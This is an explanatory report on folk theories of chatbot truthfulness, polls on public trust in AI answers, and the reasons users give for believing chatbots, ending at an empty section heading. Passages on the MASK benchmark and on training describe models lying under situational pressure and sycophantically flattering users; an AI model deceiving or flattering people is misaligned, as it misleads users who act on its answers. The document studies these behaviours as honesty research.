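# Why people expect AI to tell the truth, and how those beliefs shape reliance

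## What is a folk theory of machine truthfulness, and what counts as reliance?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, which is software that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Many users have no technical training but still have some idea of why they can believe the answers. Researchers call this kind of informal explanation a folk theory. A folk theory of machine truthfulness explains why a machine's answers are true, or at least why the machine would not mislead anyone.

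Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure wants to know whether she can add a common painkiller. She asks a chatbot. The reply is that an occasional dose is safe, and she takes the painkiller without asking anyone else. Quite different beliefs could lie behind that one act:

- The chatbot looked the answer up, in a medical reference or on the web.
- It has taken in more medicine than any doctor could read.
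- It has no opinions, so nothing slants the answer.
- It has no reason to lie. A shop earns money when she buys the painkiller, and the chatbot does not.
- The company that built it must have made sure that it tells the truth.
- It answered her earlier questions correctly.

She may also hold no such belief. Perhaps she had already decided and wanted agreement, or the question did not seem worth a call to a pharmacist. In that case, correcting her ideas about chatbots would not change her behavior.

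### Folk theories, mental models and heuristics

A folk theory is an informal explanation, held by people without technical training, of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses the term more broadly. He applies "folk" to the kind of explanation, whoever holds it, so an engineer can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. Lin also finds some truth in each misconception he examines. People go wrong when they treat a true observation about one part of the system as an account of the whole.

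*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a mental model as a functional blueprint of how a user thinks a system works, while a folk theory is looser and covers the whole system. For example, "My question goes to a search engine, and a second program summarises the results" is a mental model. "It has no reason to lie" is a folk theory, which describes no parts or steps but can still guide how a person uses the machine.

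A heuristic is a rule of thumb that a cue triggers. *The MAIN Model*, a work on how people judge credibility online, gives the example of a health page that carries the name of the American Medical Association. The name is the cue, and the rule is that expertise implies accuracy. The reader has to notice the cue when judging the page and have the rule ready in mind. The machine heuristic, "a machine did this, so it is accurate, objective and secure", has the same form. People can apply such a rule without having an explanation for it, and may produce a folk theory only when an interviewer asks for reasons. The reasons they give are therefore weak evidence of why they accepted a claim.

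The study of folk theories of technology developed around social media feeds, where a ranking algorithm selects which posts each user sees. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I Always Assumed That I Wasn’t Really That Close to [Her]*, found that 62.5% of 40 Facebook users did not know the algorithm existed. Another study of 40 Facebook users, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, found ten folk theories of the feed, and users made plans that depended on them. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds in a study of 3,375 people and grouped them statistically into theories. DeVito and colleagues concluded from 28 interviews that people assemble their theories from several sources, on and off the platform. They also stress that a folk theory has to be useful to its holder but need not be correct.

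That last point applies less well to chatbots. A user with a wrong theory of the feed can sometimes see the consequences, such as a post that her friends never mention. But she may never discover that a chatbot's answer about a painkiller was wrong, so the theory that led her to accept it will still seem useful. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups on chatbots and found that people built theories from the phrase "machine learning", their own use and analogies with familiar objects. Such theories do not always lead people to believe a chatbot. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) took flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them.

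### Accuracy, honesty and neutrality

"It tells the truth" can mean that a system is accurate, honest or neutral. A system is accurate if its output is correct. It is honest if its statements match what it represents as true and it neither intends nor tends to mislead. It is neutral if it does not favour one side, person or interest over another.

Suppose a pharmacist, instead of the chatbot, tells the woman that the painkiller is safe. She believes it and earns nothing either way, but the guidance she learned has since changed, so she is honest and neutral but wrong. If she knows the new guidance and recommends a brand that earns her a commission, which she discloses, she is accurate and honest but not neutral. If she thinks the combination is dangerous but calls it safe to make a sale, she is lying, even if the combination is in fact safe and her statement is accurate. Perceived objectivity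 is how free of bias and personal interest a source seems to the person judging it, so a white coat can raise it whether or not the pharmacist earns a commission.

Judging whether a machine is honest requires something that can count as its belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's answer to a neutral question, provided that the answer stays consistent when the question is asked again. The model is inaccurate when this belief is false. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and is intended to make the receiver think the statement is true. The benchmark tests for lying by putting the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide, and comparing what it says there with its neutral answer.

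Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Newer models have replaced these, but the result shows that a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction between a dishonest system and an incompetent one. It adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. Even a reliable test for honesty would not ensure truthfulness, according to *Truthful AI* (2021), because an honest system could still produce falsehoods systematically, for instance by revising its own beliefs whenever a falsehood would serve its goal. So the woman could prove that her chatbot is honest and still not know whether the painkiller is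 safe.

### Three grounds for trusting a source

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a way to sort the reasons honesty might feel like enough. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. Three perceptions of the other party support this willingness. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a good analyst may still be bad with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

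Each belief on the woman's list gives her one of these grounds and leaves something open.

| Belief about the chatbot | Ground it gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It looks facts up | Ability | Whether it did so this time, and where |
| It has taken in more medicine than any doctor | Ability | Whether that material comes out correctly |
| It has no opinions | Integrity, in the form of impartiality | Whether the answer is correct |
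| It has no reason to lie | Benevolence, in a thin form | Whether it is able to get the answer right |
| The company made sure it tells the truth | Integrity | Whether the company managed to |
| It was right before | Ability | Whether the earlier questions were like this one |

The belief that AI "has no reason to lie" fits least well. Research at Yale in the 1950s had treated a speaker's trustworthiness as the presence or absence of a motive to lie, and Mayer and colleagues expect a benevolent party to have less of one. But lacking a motive to deceive only removes a reason for distrust and doesn't imply goodwill. Mayer and colleagues' definition also covers only parties that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own, so benevolence doesn't apply to a chatbot if the user thinks it wants nothing at all.

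Some philosophers go further and argue that it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine, because a machine has no goodwill and people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that people treat AI systems as social agents whether or not the philosophers are right. In one study they cite, participants thought "I trust the AI" sounded natural and "I trust the moon" sounded odd. A meta-analysis in the same review found that performance predicted trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles, so beliefs about a system's character may matter more for chatbots and social robots.

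The three grounds can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues describe a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability and damages the career of the person he wants to help. Similarly, the belief that an AI "would not lie to me" is about its benevolence, so it does not support the conclusion that "the answer is right," which also depends on the AI's ability.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Whether these beliefs are true depends on how the system works. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents, and the developer adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the training corpus for one Claude model at more than ten trillion tokens of text. After training, the model retains the weights but no longer has the documents. OpenAI's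 *Approach to data and AI* describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases". Lin notes that models reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones, but most output recombines patterns from many sources.

Developers then train the model further on sample requests with good replies. They also have people compare replies, and adjust the model's weights towards the kind that people prefer. Another model may grade replies against written criteria, or a program may check the answer to a sum. A person who knows no pharmacology can reward a clear, confident reply about a painkiller without knowing whether it is right. Raters may also favour replies that agree with them, which is one route to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without justification.

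This stage also undermines the belief that "it has no opinions". Anthropic says its aim in this further training, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, was an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Lin argues that the later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the pretraining text already carried the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. He therefore rejects the idea that the developer's values are a removable filter on top of a neutral machine. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, separate filters interrupt answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but part of the censorship is in the weights. Outside groups have altered those weights to get answers on the same topics.

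When the woman sends her question, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company running the product on matters such as tone, role and forbidden topics. These instructions and the model's earlier training both shape its self-presentation, meaning what its output states or implies about the model's nature, knowledge, motives and limits. The model produces a line such as "I have no personal opinions" by the same process as the rest of the reply, not by inspecting itself.

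The model then computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. This cycle doesn't require a source, but in many products the model can issue a search query, and the software places the text it finds next to the question. Lin cites a test in which retrieved text raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0% relative to the same model without it. "It looks facts up" is therefore true of only some answers, and even when the model does search, it may find a bad page or misread a good one.

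People who say an AI "has no reason to lie" are right that the model earns no commission. But the company behind it has commercial interests, training favours replies that people like, and experiments by Ren and colleagues show that situational pressure can lead a model to contradict the answer it gives under neutral conditions. A model can also give a wrong answer about a painkiller without lying.

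### Reliance and warranted trust

Reliance means accepting a system's answer or acting on it, which is different from saying that one trusts it. The woman relied on the chatbot when she swallowed the painkiller, even if she would have told a survey that she didn't trust it. Everett and colleagues distinguish between judging a system trustworthy, having an attitude of trust towards it and performing a trusting act, and they report mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

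Overreliance is accepting a system's wrong answers. Appropriate reliance is accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so a person can also fall short by rejecting right answers. Suppose eight of a chatbot's ten replies are right. A user who accepts all ten has over-relied twice. If a warning leads her to reject the two wrong replies and four of the right ones, she no longer over-relies, but she loses the benefit of half the right replies.

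Appropriate reliance concerns which answers a person accepts, while warranted trust concerns why she accepts them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trustworthiness means the capacity to keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers about medicines. The paper's example is a system with a polished interface. A developer with a large budget tends to produce both a polished interface and a good model, but the polish does not make the predictions correct. A user who trusts the system because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model is good.

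The definition comes with a test, in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The person must also have something at stake, since Jacovi and Miller hold that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Most of the woman's possible beliefs would do badly on this test. A worse chatbot would also have no commission to earn and no opinions that she could detect. Trust based on past answers could pass, but only if she could find out which of them were right. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the painkiller was safe, she was right to accept the answer, but a belief about the chatbot's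 motives would have led her to accept the opposite answer just as readily.

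## How far do people say they trust AI answers?

Most people who use a chatbot to answer a factual question say they trust the answer. In polls of the general public, far fewer people say they trust "AI", sometimes fewer than one in ten.

### Wide use and a wary public

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults about AI in February 2026 for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) and published the results in June. When asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. In 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The 2024 figure includes people who had tried a chatbot only once, so use has probably grown by more than these figures suggest. In 2026, 60% also said they "ever read" the AI summaries at the top of search results. Yet only 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over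 the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Of those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

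*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), from a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, puts weekly chatbot use at 51% in the six countries with earlier data. Most people who used AI for a particular purpose trusted it for that purpose: 75% of those who asked it factual questions, 76% of those who asked for advice and 72% of those who used it for news.

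A US survey from October 2025 seems to show the opposite. The Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 2,954 Americans how much of the time they trusted political information from AI chatbots, social media and traditional media (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*). Only 12% trusted chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", compared with 20% for social media and 37% for traditional media. More than half said they almost never trusted chatbots.

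### Confidence since the 2024 election

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has asked Americans since 2023 whether AI answers are reliable. In October 2023, 61% of 1,017 adults said they were not confident that information from chatbots "like ChatGPT or Bing Chat" was reliable and factual (AP-NORC, 2023).

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) surveyed 1,019 adults about three months before the 2024 US presidential election and found that 64% were not confident that "information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results" was reliable and factual. *Most in new survey wary of AI-powered election information* (Fortinsky, 2024) reports that 38% were not very confident, 26% were not at all confident and 30% were somewhat confident. Only 27% trusted AI at least a moderate amount for accurate information about the election's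 outcome. *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results* (Swenson and Sanders, 2024) quotes a 68-year-old businessman who used ChatGPT almost every day to draft marketing emails but would never ask it about the election. He said, "I just don't think AI produces truth."

When AP-NORC repeated the confidence question with 1,036 adults in the summer of 2026, the share who were not confident had fallen to 49% since 2024 (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026). Only 9% were extremely or very confident, which leaves about four in ten who were "somewhat confident". The share who thought chatbot results were always or often based on facts rose from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2026.

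The poll also asked how much people trusted 15 sources for information about the government. Chatbots still came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. But the share who trusted them "not at all" fell from 61% to 41%, according to AP-NORC's full results. Much of the change since 2024 therefore came from fewer people distrusting chatbots outright.

### How much of the distrust comes from non-users?

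Polls of the general public include many people who never use a chatbot. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences, reports that 20% of all respondents trusted news from chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. These figures imply that users make up roughly a tenth of the sample, which is close to the 10% who got news from a chatbot in a given week. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects the views of non-users.

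Even among people who get news from chatbots, few have a great deal of confidence in it. In February 2026, the Media Insight Project, a collaboration between AP-NORC and several journalism organisations, asked 1,092 US adults how much confidence they had in news from various sources, with the option to say they didn't use a source. Half chose that option for chatbots. Among the rest, about 8% had a great deal of confidence in chatbot news, half had "only some" and around 40% had hardly any (*The Evolving News Landscape*, 2026).

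Non-users may also stay away because they distrust chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 45% of non-users gave "I don't trust them to give accurate information" as a major reason, and another 30% called it a minor one. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%. If distrust keeps people away, users are more trusting from the start. Using a chatbot may also make people more trusting, as they get answers that seem right. Surveying each person only once can't separate these two effects, so the 75% in Simon's figures doesn't show that using chatbots makes people trust them more.

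### "AI" and the chatbot people use

A person can be worried about AI and still trust the chatbot on her phone. When Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, only 29% named chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type. A survey question about "AI" therefore measures feelings about many things besides the answers AI gives.

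Confidence in AI information rose between 2024 and 2026, but the share of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI would do more to hurt society than to help it also rose, from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. If both questions measured one general feeling about AI, confidence should have fallen as pessimism grew. Chatbot users surveyed by Pew were also more positive about their own experience than the public was about AI's future, with 58% saying that chatbots helped how informed they were and 10% saying that chatbots hurt it.

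The name used in a survey question also affects the answers. In May 2026, 6% of 2,102 US adult citizens told YouGov (2026) that they had got news from "AI chatbots" in the past month, but 10% said they had got news from ChatGPT when the list included it by name. Some people evidently don't think of ChatGPT as an "AI chatbot". YouGov's comparison concerns use, however, and a direct test would ask the same people to rate their trust in "AI" and in the chatbot they use. People trust the companies behind chatbots even less than they trust AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026).

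### Does trust depend on the topic?

The businessman who used ChatGPT for emails but not for politics chose whether to use it based on the topic. The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), which surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about six sources of information, including chatbots. Each participant rated the sources for two randomly chosen topics out of six, using a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

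| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Trust is much lower for personal relationships, where many questions have no factual answer. Among the other five topics it varies by only eight percentage points, and a majority trusts chatbots even on elections. Topic therefore explains little of the gap between the high and low polls. AP-NORC's confidence question doesn't mention a topic, yet only 9% of respondents say they are extremely or very confident.

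Simon's figures vary even less by topic, but each covers only people who already used AI for that purpose. The 76% figure for trust in a chatbot's advice, for example, leaves out people who would never ask one for advice.

Participants in the UK study generally trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television and much more than social media. On climate change, however, they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. Americans in the Weidenbaum survey trusted chatbots less than both traditional and social media. Search and chatbots are also harder to separate than the UK ranking suggests. Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 57% of people had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the past week, so someone who says they trust Google more than a chatbot may be thinking of a page that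 opens with AI text.

### Countries and age groups

In the Reuters Institute's news survey, markets with more trust in chatbot news also had more people using it. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 14% of people in South Korea used chatbots for news each week, compared with 6% in the US and 4% in the UK. In the UK, 6% of people trusted the answers, compared with 20% across all markets. General attitudes to AI also differ between countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup study, while people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry.

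The UK figure is hard to reconcile with Enock and Margetts's finding that 63% of UK adults trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections. One difference is that they recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of their participants had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which they cite, found that 58% of the UK public had used one and 35% used one weekly.

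The odds of trusting chatbots on elections (the share who trust them divided by the share who don't) were 3.27 times as high among weekly users as among other participants. That works out to about 72% trust among weekly users and 44% among everyone else. As a rough correction, reweighting the sample so that 35% are weekly users lowers total trust from 63% to about 54%. The unusual sample thus accounts for about nine points, so most of the gap must come from the questions. One question was about news and the other about election information, and the UK study counted "somewhat" as trust.

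People also consult AI about politics, despite its low score for news. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, from the newsletter anchorchange, cites research by the think tank Demos in which one in five UK adults reported using a chatbot or AI search service for information about that year's elections. Demos also asked AI services questions about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of them, including wrong election dates.

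Younger Americans are more likely than older ones to trust chatbots, though only a minority of either group does. In the Weidenbaum survey, 17% of adults under 30 trusted them for political information, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. The Media Insight Project surveyed 1,009 teenagers as well as adults, and 11% of the teenagers had a great deal of confidence in news from chatbots, compared with 4% of the adults.

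Enock and Margetts found a small difference in the other direction. Each extra decade of age was associated with 12 to 14% higher odds of trusting chatbots on elections, legal matters and health. But their analysis compares people with similar habits of use, and older people use chatbots less. Both patterns could hold if fewer older people use chatbots but those who do trust them slightly more than younger users do. Older people who sign up for online studies may also be unusually comfortable with technology.

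Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, but they are also more likely to expect AI to harm society. According to a summary of the Pew survey by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Довіри мало. Лише 16% американців вважають, що ШІ принесе користь суспільству* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 65. Harm to society was expected by 48% of adults under 30 and 37% of those over 50.

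### What a trust question leaves open

The share of people who "trust" AI answers depends heavily on which replies the pollster counts as trust.

| Source | Who answered | What they rated | Replies counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | People in nine countries who used AI for factual questions, 2026 | The answers | Trusting them | 75% |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Chatbot information on elections | "Somewhat" or "very much" | 63% |
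| Reuters Institute | News audiences in many countries, 2026 | News from chatbots | Trusting it | 20% |
| Shin | 2,954 US adults, October 2025 | Political information from chatbots | "Most of the time" or "just about always" | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, July and August 2026 | Information from AI, chatbots or search results | "Extremely" or "very" confident | 9% |

Many people give lukewarm answers, so reported trust depends on whether those answers count as trust. If AP-NORC's "somewhat confident" group counted, its figure would rise from 9% to about half. If only "very much" counted in the UK study, trust on elections would fall from 63% to under 16%. Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

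"Trust" in AI can mean trust in its accuracy, honesty or neutrality, and poll questions do not always separate these. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of 2,585 US respondents surveyed in June said they had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information. Because the question combined the two qualities, someone who thinks chatbots are accurate but biased had no good way to answer.

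The Media Insight Project asked about accuracy and fairness separately, by having people choose the best of four kinds of news source for each. Among adults, 9% chose chatbots as best at getting the facts right and 10% as best at treating all sides fairly. For teenagers the figures were 17% and 21%, a difference within the poll's margin of error. People may choose a favourite source and credit it with both qualities. The questions here don't cover whether a chatbot would lie or why anyone believes it, although one poll covered how people think ChatGPT finds its answers.

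Survey answers about trust also don't show what people do. In the nine-country survey, 64% of users gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon concludes that trust isn't central to why people rely on AI. But in the Reuters Institute's news survey, people who trusted chatbots were several times more likely to use them for news, and trust was more strongly linked to use for chatbots than for social media. To reconcile these findings, Enock and Margetts suggest that people may pick a convenient source they trust enough over a better one that takes more effort. If so, people would need some trust in a chatbot to consider using it, but how often they used it would depend on convenience.

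In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users said they used one for medical advice. That answer doesn't show whether they acted on the advice or checked it first.

Trust figures also don't measure whether the trust is warranted. Chatbots became more accurate between 2023 and 2026, but people could equally have grown more confident because they were more familiar with them. Only 20% of Americans told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

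## What reasons do people give for believing a chatbot?

Trust polls rarely ask people why they believe an answer. When researchers do ask, users give four reasons: the chatbot looks the answer up, it shows its sources, it combines many sources and so gives a balanced view, and it has no opinions and so cannot be biased. Each reason is partly true but depends on an assumption that people seldom state, and that assumption is usually where the reasoning fails.

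### What users told interviewers

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of these arguments. For this study, staff at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), which researches journalism and technology, interviewed 27 people in the US and 26 in India in October 2025. CNTI recruited through Respondent, a website that finds research participants, and accepted only people who used a chatbot at least weekly and followed current events at least somewhat closely. It sought a mix of ages, incomes, education levels and politics. After about 18 interviews in each country, it looked for people it had missed, such as those aged 55 and over.

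Each interview was an hour-long video call. CNTI's *About This Study* describes the think-aloud method, in which the interviewee shares her screen, asks a chatbot a question and talks through what she is doing, then goes back over old conversations. People give unreliable accounts of their own habits, but this method let the interviewer see whether someone who praised a chatbot's sources ever opened one.

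The interviews can't show how common any belief is. CNTI chose people for variety, and its report generally includes any theme that at least three interviewees in one country shared. All the interviewees were regular users, so the study left out people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them. The researchers add that their high regard for journalism may have influenced the conversations, which matters because many interviewees preferred chatbots to the news.

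Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* generally liked chatbots and disliked news media, but few could explain how either journalists or chatbots work. Well over half remembered a chatbot giving them wrong information at least once, though few could describe a case. Nobody had stopped using chatbots because of it; they corrected the chatbot and carried on. The study suggests that people are forgiving because they can reply to a chatbot and get another answer, which a news article doesn't allow.

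### Where the theories come from

Focus groups run by Li and colleagues help explain how people arrive at such arguments. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what kind of thing it is, and what a user can expect of it.

People's theories about chatbots draw on the phrase "machine learning", personal use and familiar comparisons, each of which can mislead. "Learning" suggests a student who has understood the material, and some of CNTI's interviewees assumed that a chatbot had "read" and understood the pages it linked to. Personal use misleads when people don't notice wrong answers. Comparing a chatbot to a library suggests that someone has chosen its sources, as librarians choose books. Li and colleagues also found that people's theories shape how they use chatbots. That would explain why some of CNTI's interviewees told a chatbot to use only "verified" sources,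 which makes sense if the main risk is that it will pick the wrong source.

Children can start from a different idea of trustworthiness. For *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 pupils, aged about 8 to 18, built 119 chatbots. The pupils used sliders from 1 to 3 to set traits such as how confidently the chatbot phrased its answers and how openly it explained its limits. The average confidence setting was 2.68 among elementary pupils, 2.62 among those aged 10 to 13, and 2.29 among those aged 14 to 18. The oldest pupils set openness about limits higher than the others did.

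Pupils aged 10 to 13 also made 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil turned confidence "way up" on such a chatbot but chose a medium setting for a study helper, so that it would accept correction. Another pupil who had built a chatbot to be wrong called both of their chatbots trustworthy "because they both do what they're meant to do".

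In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a chatbot built to give wrong answers fulfils its contract with its builder by giving them. A classmate who asks it a real question expects a correct answer, which is a different contract. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that younger pupils base trust on whether a chatbot fulfils its purpose, while older pupils base it on openness about limits. The age difference is tentative because the oldest group had only 15 pupils, the workshops differed by age and the researchers did not interview the youngest pupils. Adults can also assume that a chatbot that works well is right. CNTI's interviewees praised chatbots for being fast, tidy and friendly, but these qualities don't make an answer correct.

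### "It looks the answer up"

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked 2,301 American adults in August 2025 how ChatGPT answers a question. 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows prewritten responses. About two-thirds therefore believed the answer existed before anyone asked. Some may never have thought about it before and just picked the option that seemed most likely. Still, the same belief came up in CNTI's open conversations, where one Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored.

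Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The chatbot finds the answer in a database or on a page.
2. The database or page is correct.
3. The chatbot passes on what it found without changing it.

So the answer is correct.

People tend to state only the first of these beliefs, that the chatbot looks up its answers. This is false whenever a model answers only from what it learned in training. A database with no entry for a drug returns nothing, but a model can still produce a fluent sentence about the drug. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports a test of factual questions that the model had to answer from training alone. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. How readily a model guesses therefore depends on its training, and a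 user who thinks the model looks up its answers has no reason to wonder whether she is reading a guess.

The belief that chatbots give prewritten responses fits the scripted customer-service programs that many people used before ChatGPT. It could also lead people to trust a chatbot, since they would assume that someone at the company had written and approved each reply. But a large language model generates each reply when the user asks, so nobody reads it before the user does.

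The belief that chatbots look up their answers has become partly true. ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released in 2022, but many chatbots now can. If the woman who asked about a painkiller sees links beside the reply, the chatbot probably did look something up.

But AI wrote some of the pages that chatbots find. *Synthetic Sources? (2026)* examined four search engines that write answers with AI. A program that detects AI-generated text classified about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But when a chatbot cites one, it may be relying on text that another model wrote without looking anything up.

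Chatbots do better against deliberate falsehoods than this might suggest. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots handled the questions surprisingly well. The AI summaries at the top of search results were less dependable, though this varied by product, so a person's good experiences with a chatbot don't show that the summary above her search results is equally reliable.

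A chatbot can answer wrongly even when it draws on a good page, because the model rewrites what it finds. The BBC gave four chatbots material from its website, asked them questions about the news, and found "significant inaccuracies" and distortions in the answers (AllSides, 2025). Newer models have replaced the ones the BBC tested, so the result is poor evidence of how often this happens now, but it does show that retrieving the right page and reporting it correctly are separate tasks.

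Chatbots also make errors when their information is out of date. One of CNTI's interviewees asked about American college football games and got the previous year's schedule. Another noticed that every article a chatbot linked to dated from early 2024. Both caught the problem because they already knew the subject, an advantage people don't have when they ask about an unfamiliar medicine.

### "It shows its sources"

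CNTI's interviewees often took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. They opened the list of sources or hovered over a link to see which site it led to, and judged the answer by the site's reputation, but few opened the pages. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

People who believe a chatbot because it links to sources are assuming that the sources are credible and that the reply reflects what they contain. Looking at a website's name tests only whether the source is credible. A link to a national health service beside a sentence about painkillers shows where the claim might have come from, but the page may not support it.

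Researchers who study citations check each claim against its source. *Cited but Not Verified (2026)* evaluates "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each cited claim, it checks whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page's facts support the claim. The paper cites earlier work that reported citation hallucination rates of 11 to 57% across commercial models. That range is too wide for a user to judge the odds for any one link, but even the lowest rate means that roughly one citation in nine was hallucinated.

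Two standard measures capture different ways citations go wrong. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. An answer with one excellent link and nine unsupported sentences has high precision and low recall, but it looks well sourced to someone glancing at the link. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption (2026)* makes the same point about individual links, which can fail to support the sentences they follow.

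A chatbot can also cite different sources when it is asked the same question again. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility (2026)* criticises earlier studies for treating a single set of citations as a stable fact about a system. Someone who checks the links in one answer therefore learns less than she might think about the answer another person will get.

The American who relied on being able to double-check had a reasonable idea, but it works better for newspapers than for chatbots. A newspaper prints one article for thousands of readers. If a few of them check its sources, they may expose a false claim and embarrass the author, so even readers who check nothing get some protection. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and if she doesn't check its sources, probably nobody will.

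Some interviewees checked answers, usually because a reply clashed with what they already thought or because a mistake would have serious consequences. For legal rights and procedures, they went to government or law-firm websites. An Indian interviewee instead checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold prices matched their own thinking. Checking only what feels wrong is a weaker method because it misses errors that fit the user's expectations.

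The most common way to check an answer was to ask a second chatbot. This catches some mistakes, but the two answers are not independent if the chatbots' makers trained them on much the same text. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, from the technology site The Decoder, suggests that xAI's chatbot Grok may even have learned from other chatbots' output. Opening the cited page is a better check. The argument is right that links to sources make an answer easier to verify, but they help only if someone uses them to check it.

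### "It combines many sources, so it is balanced"

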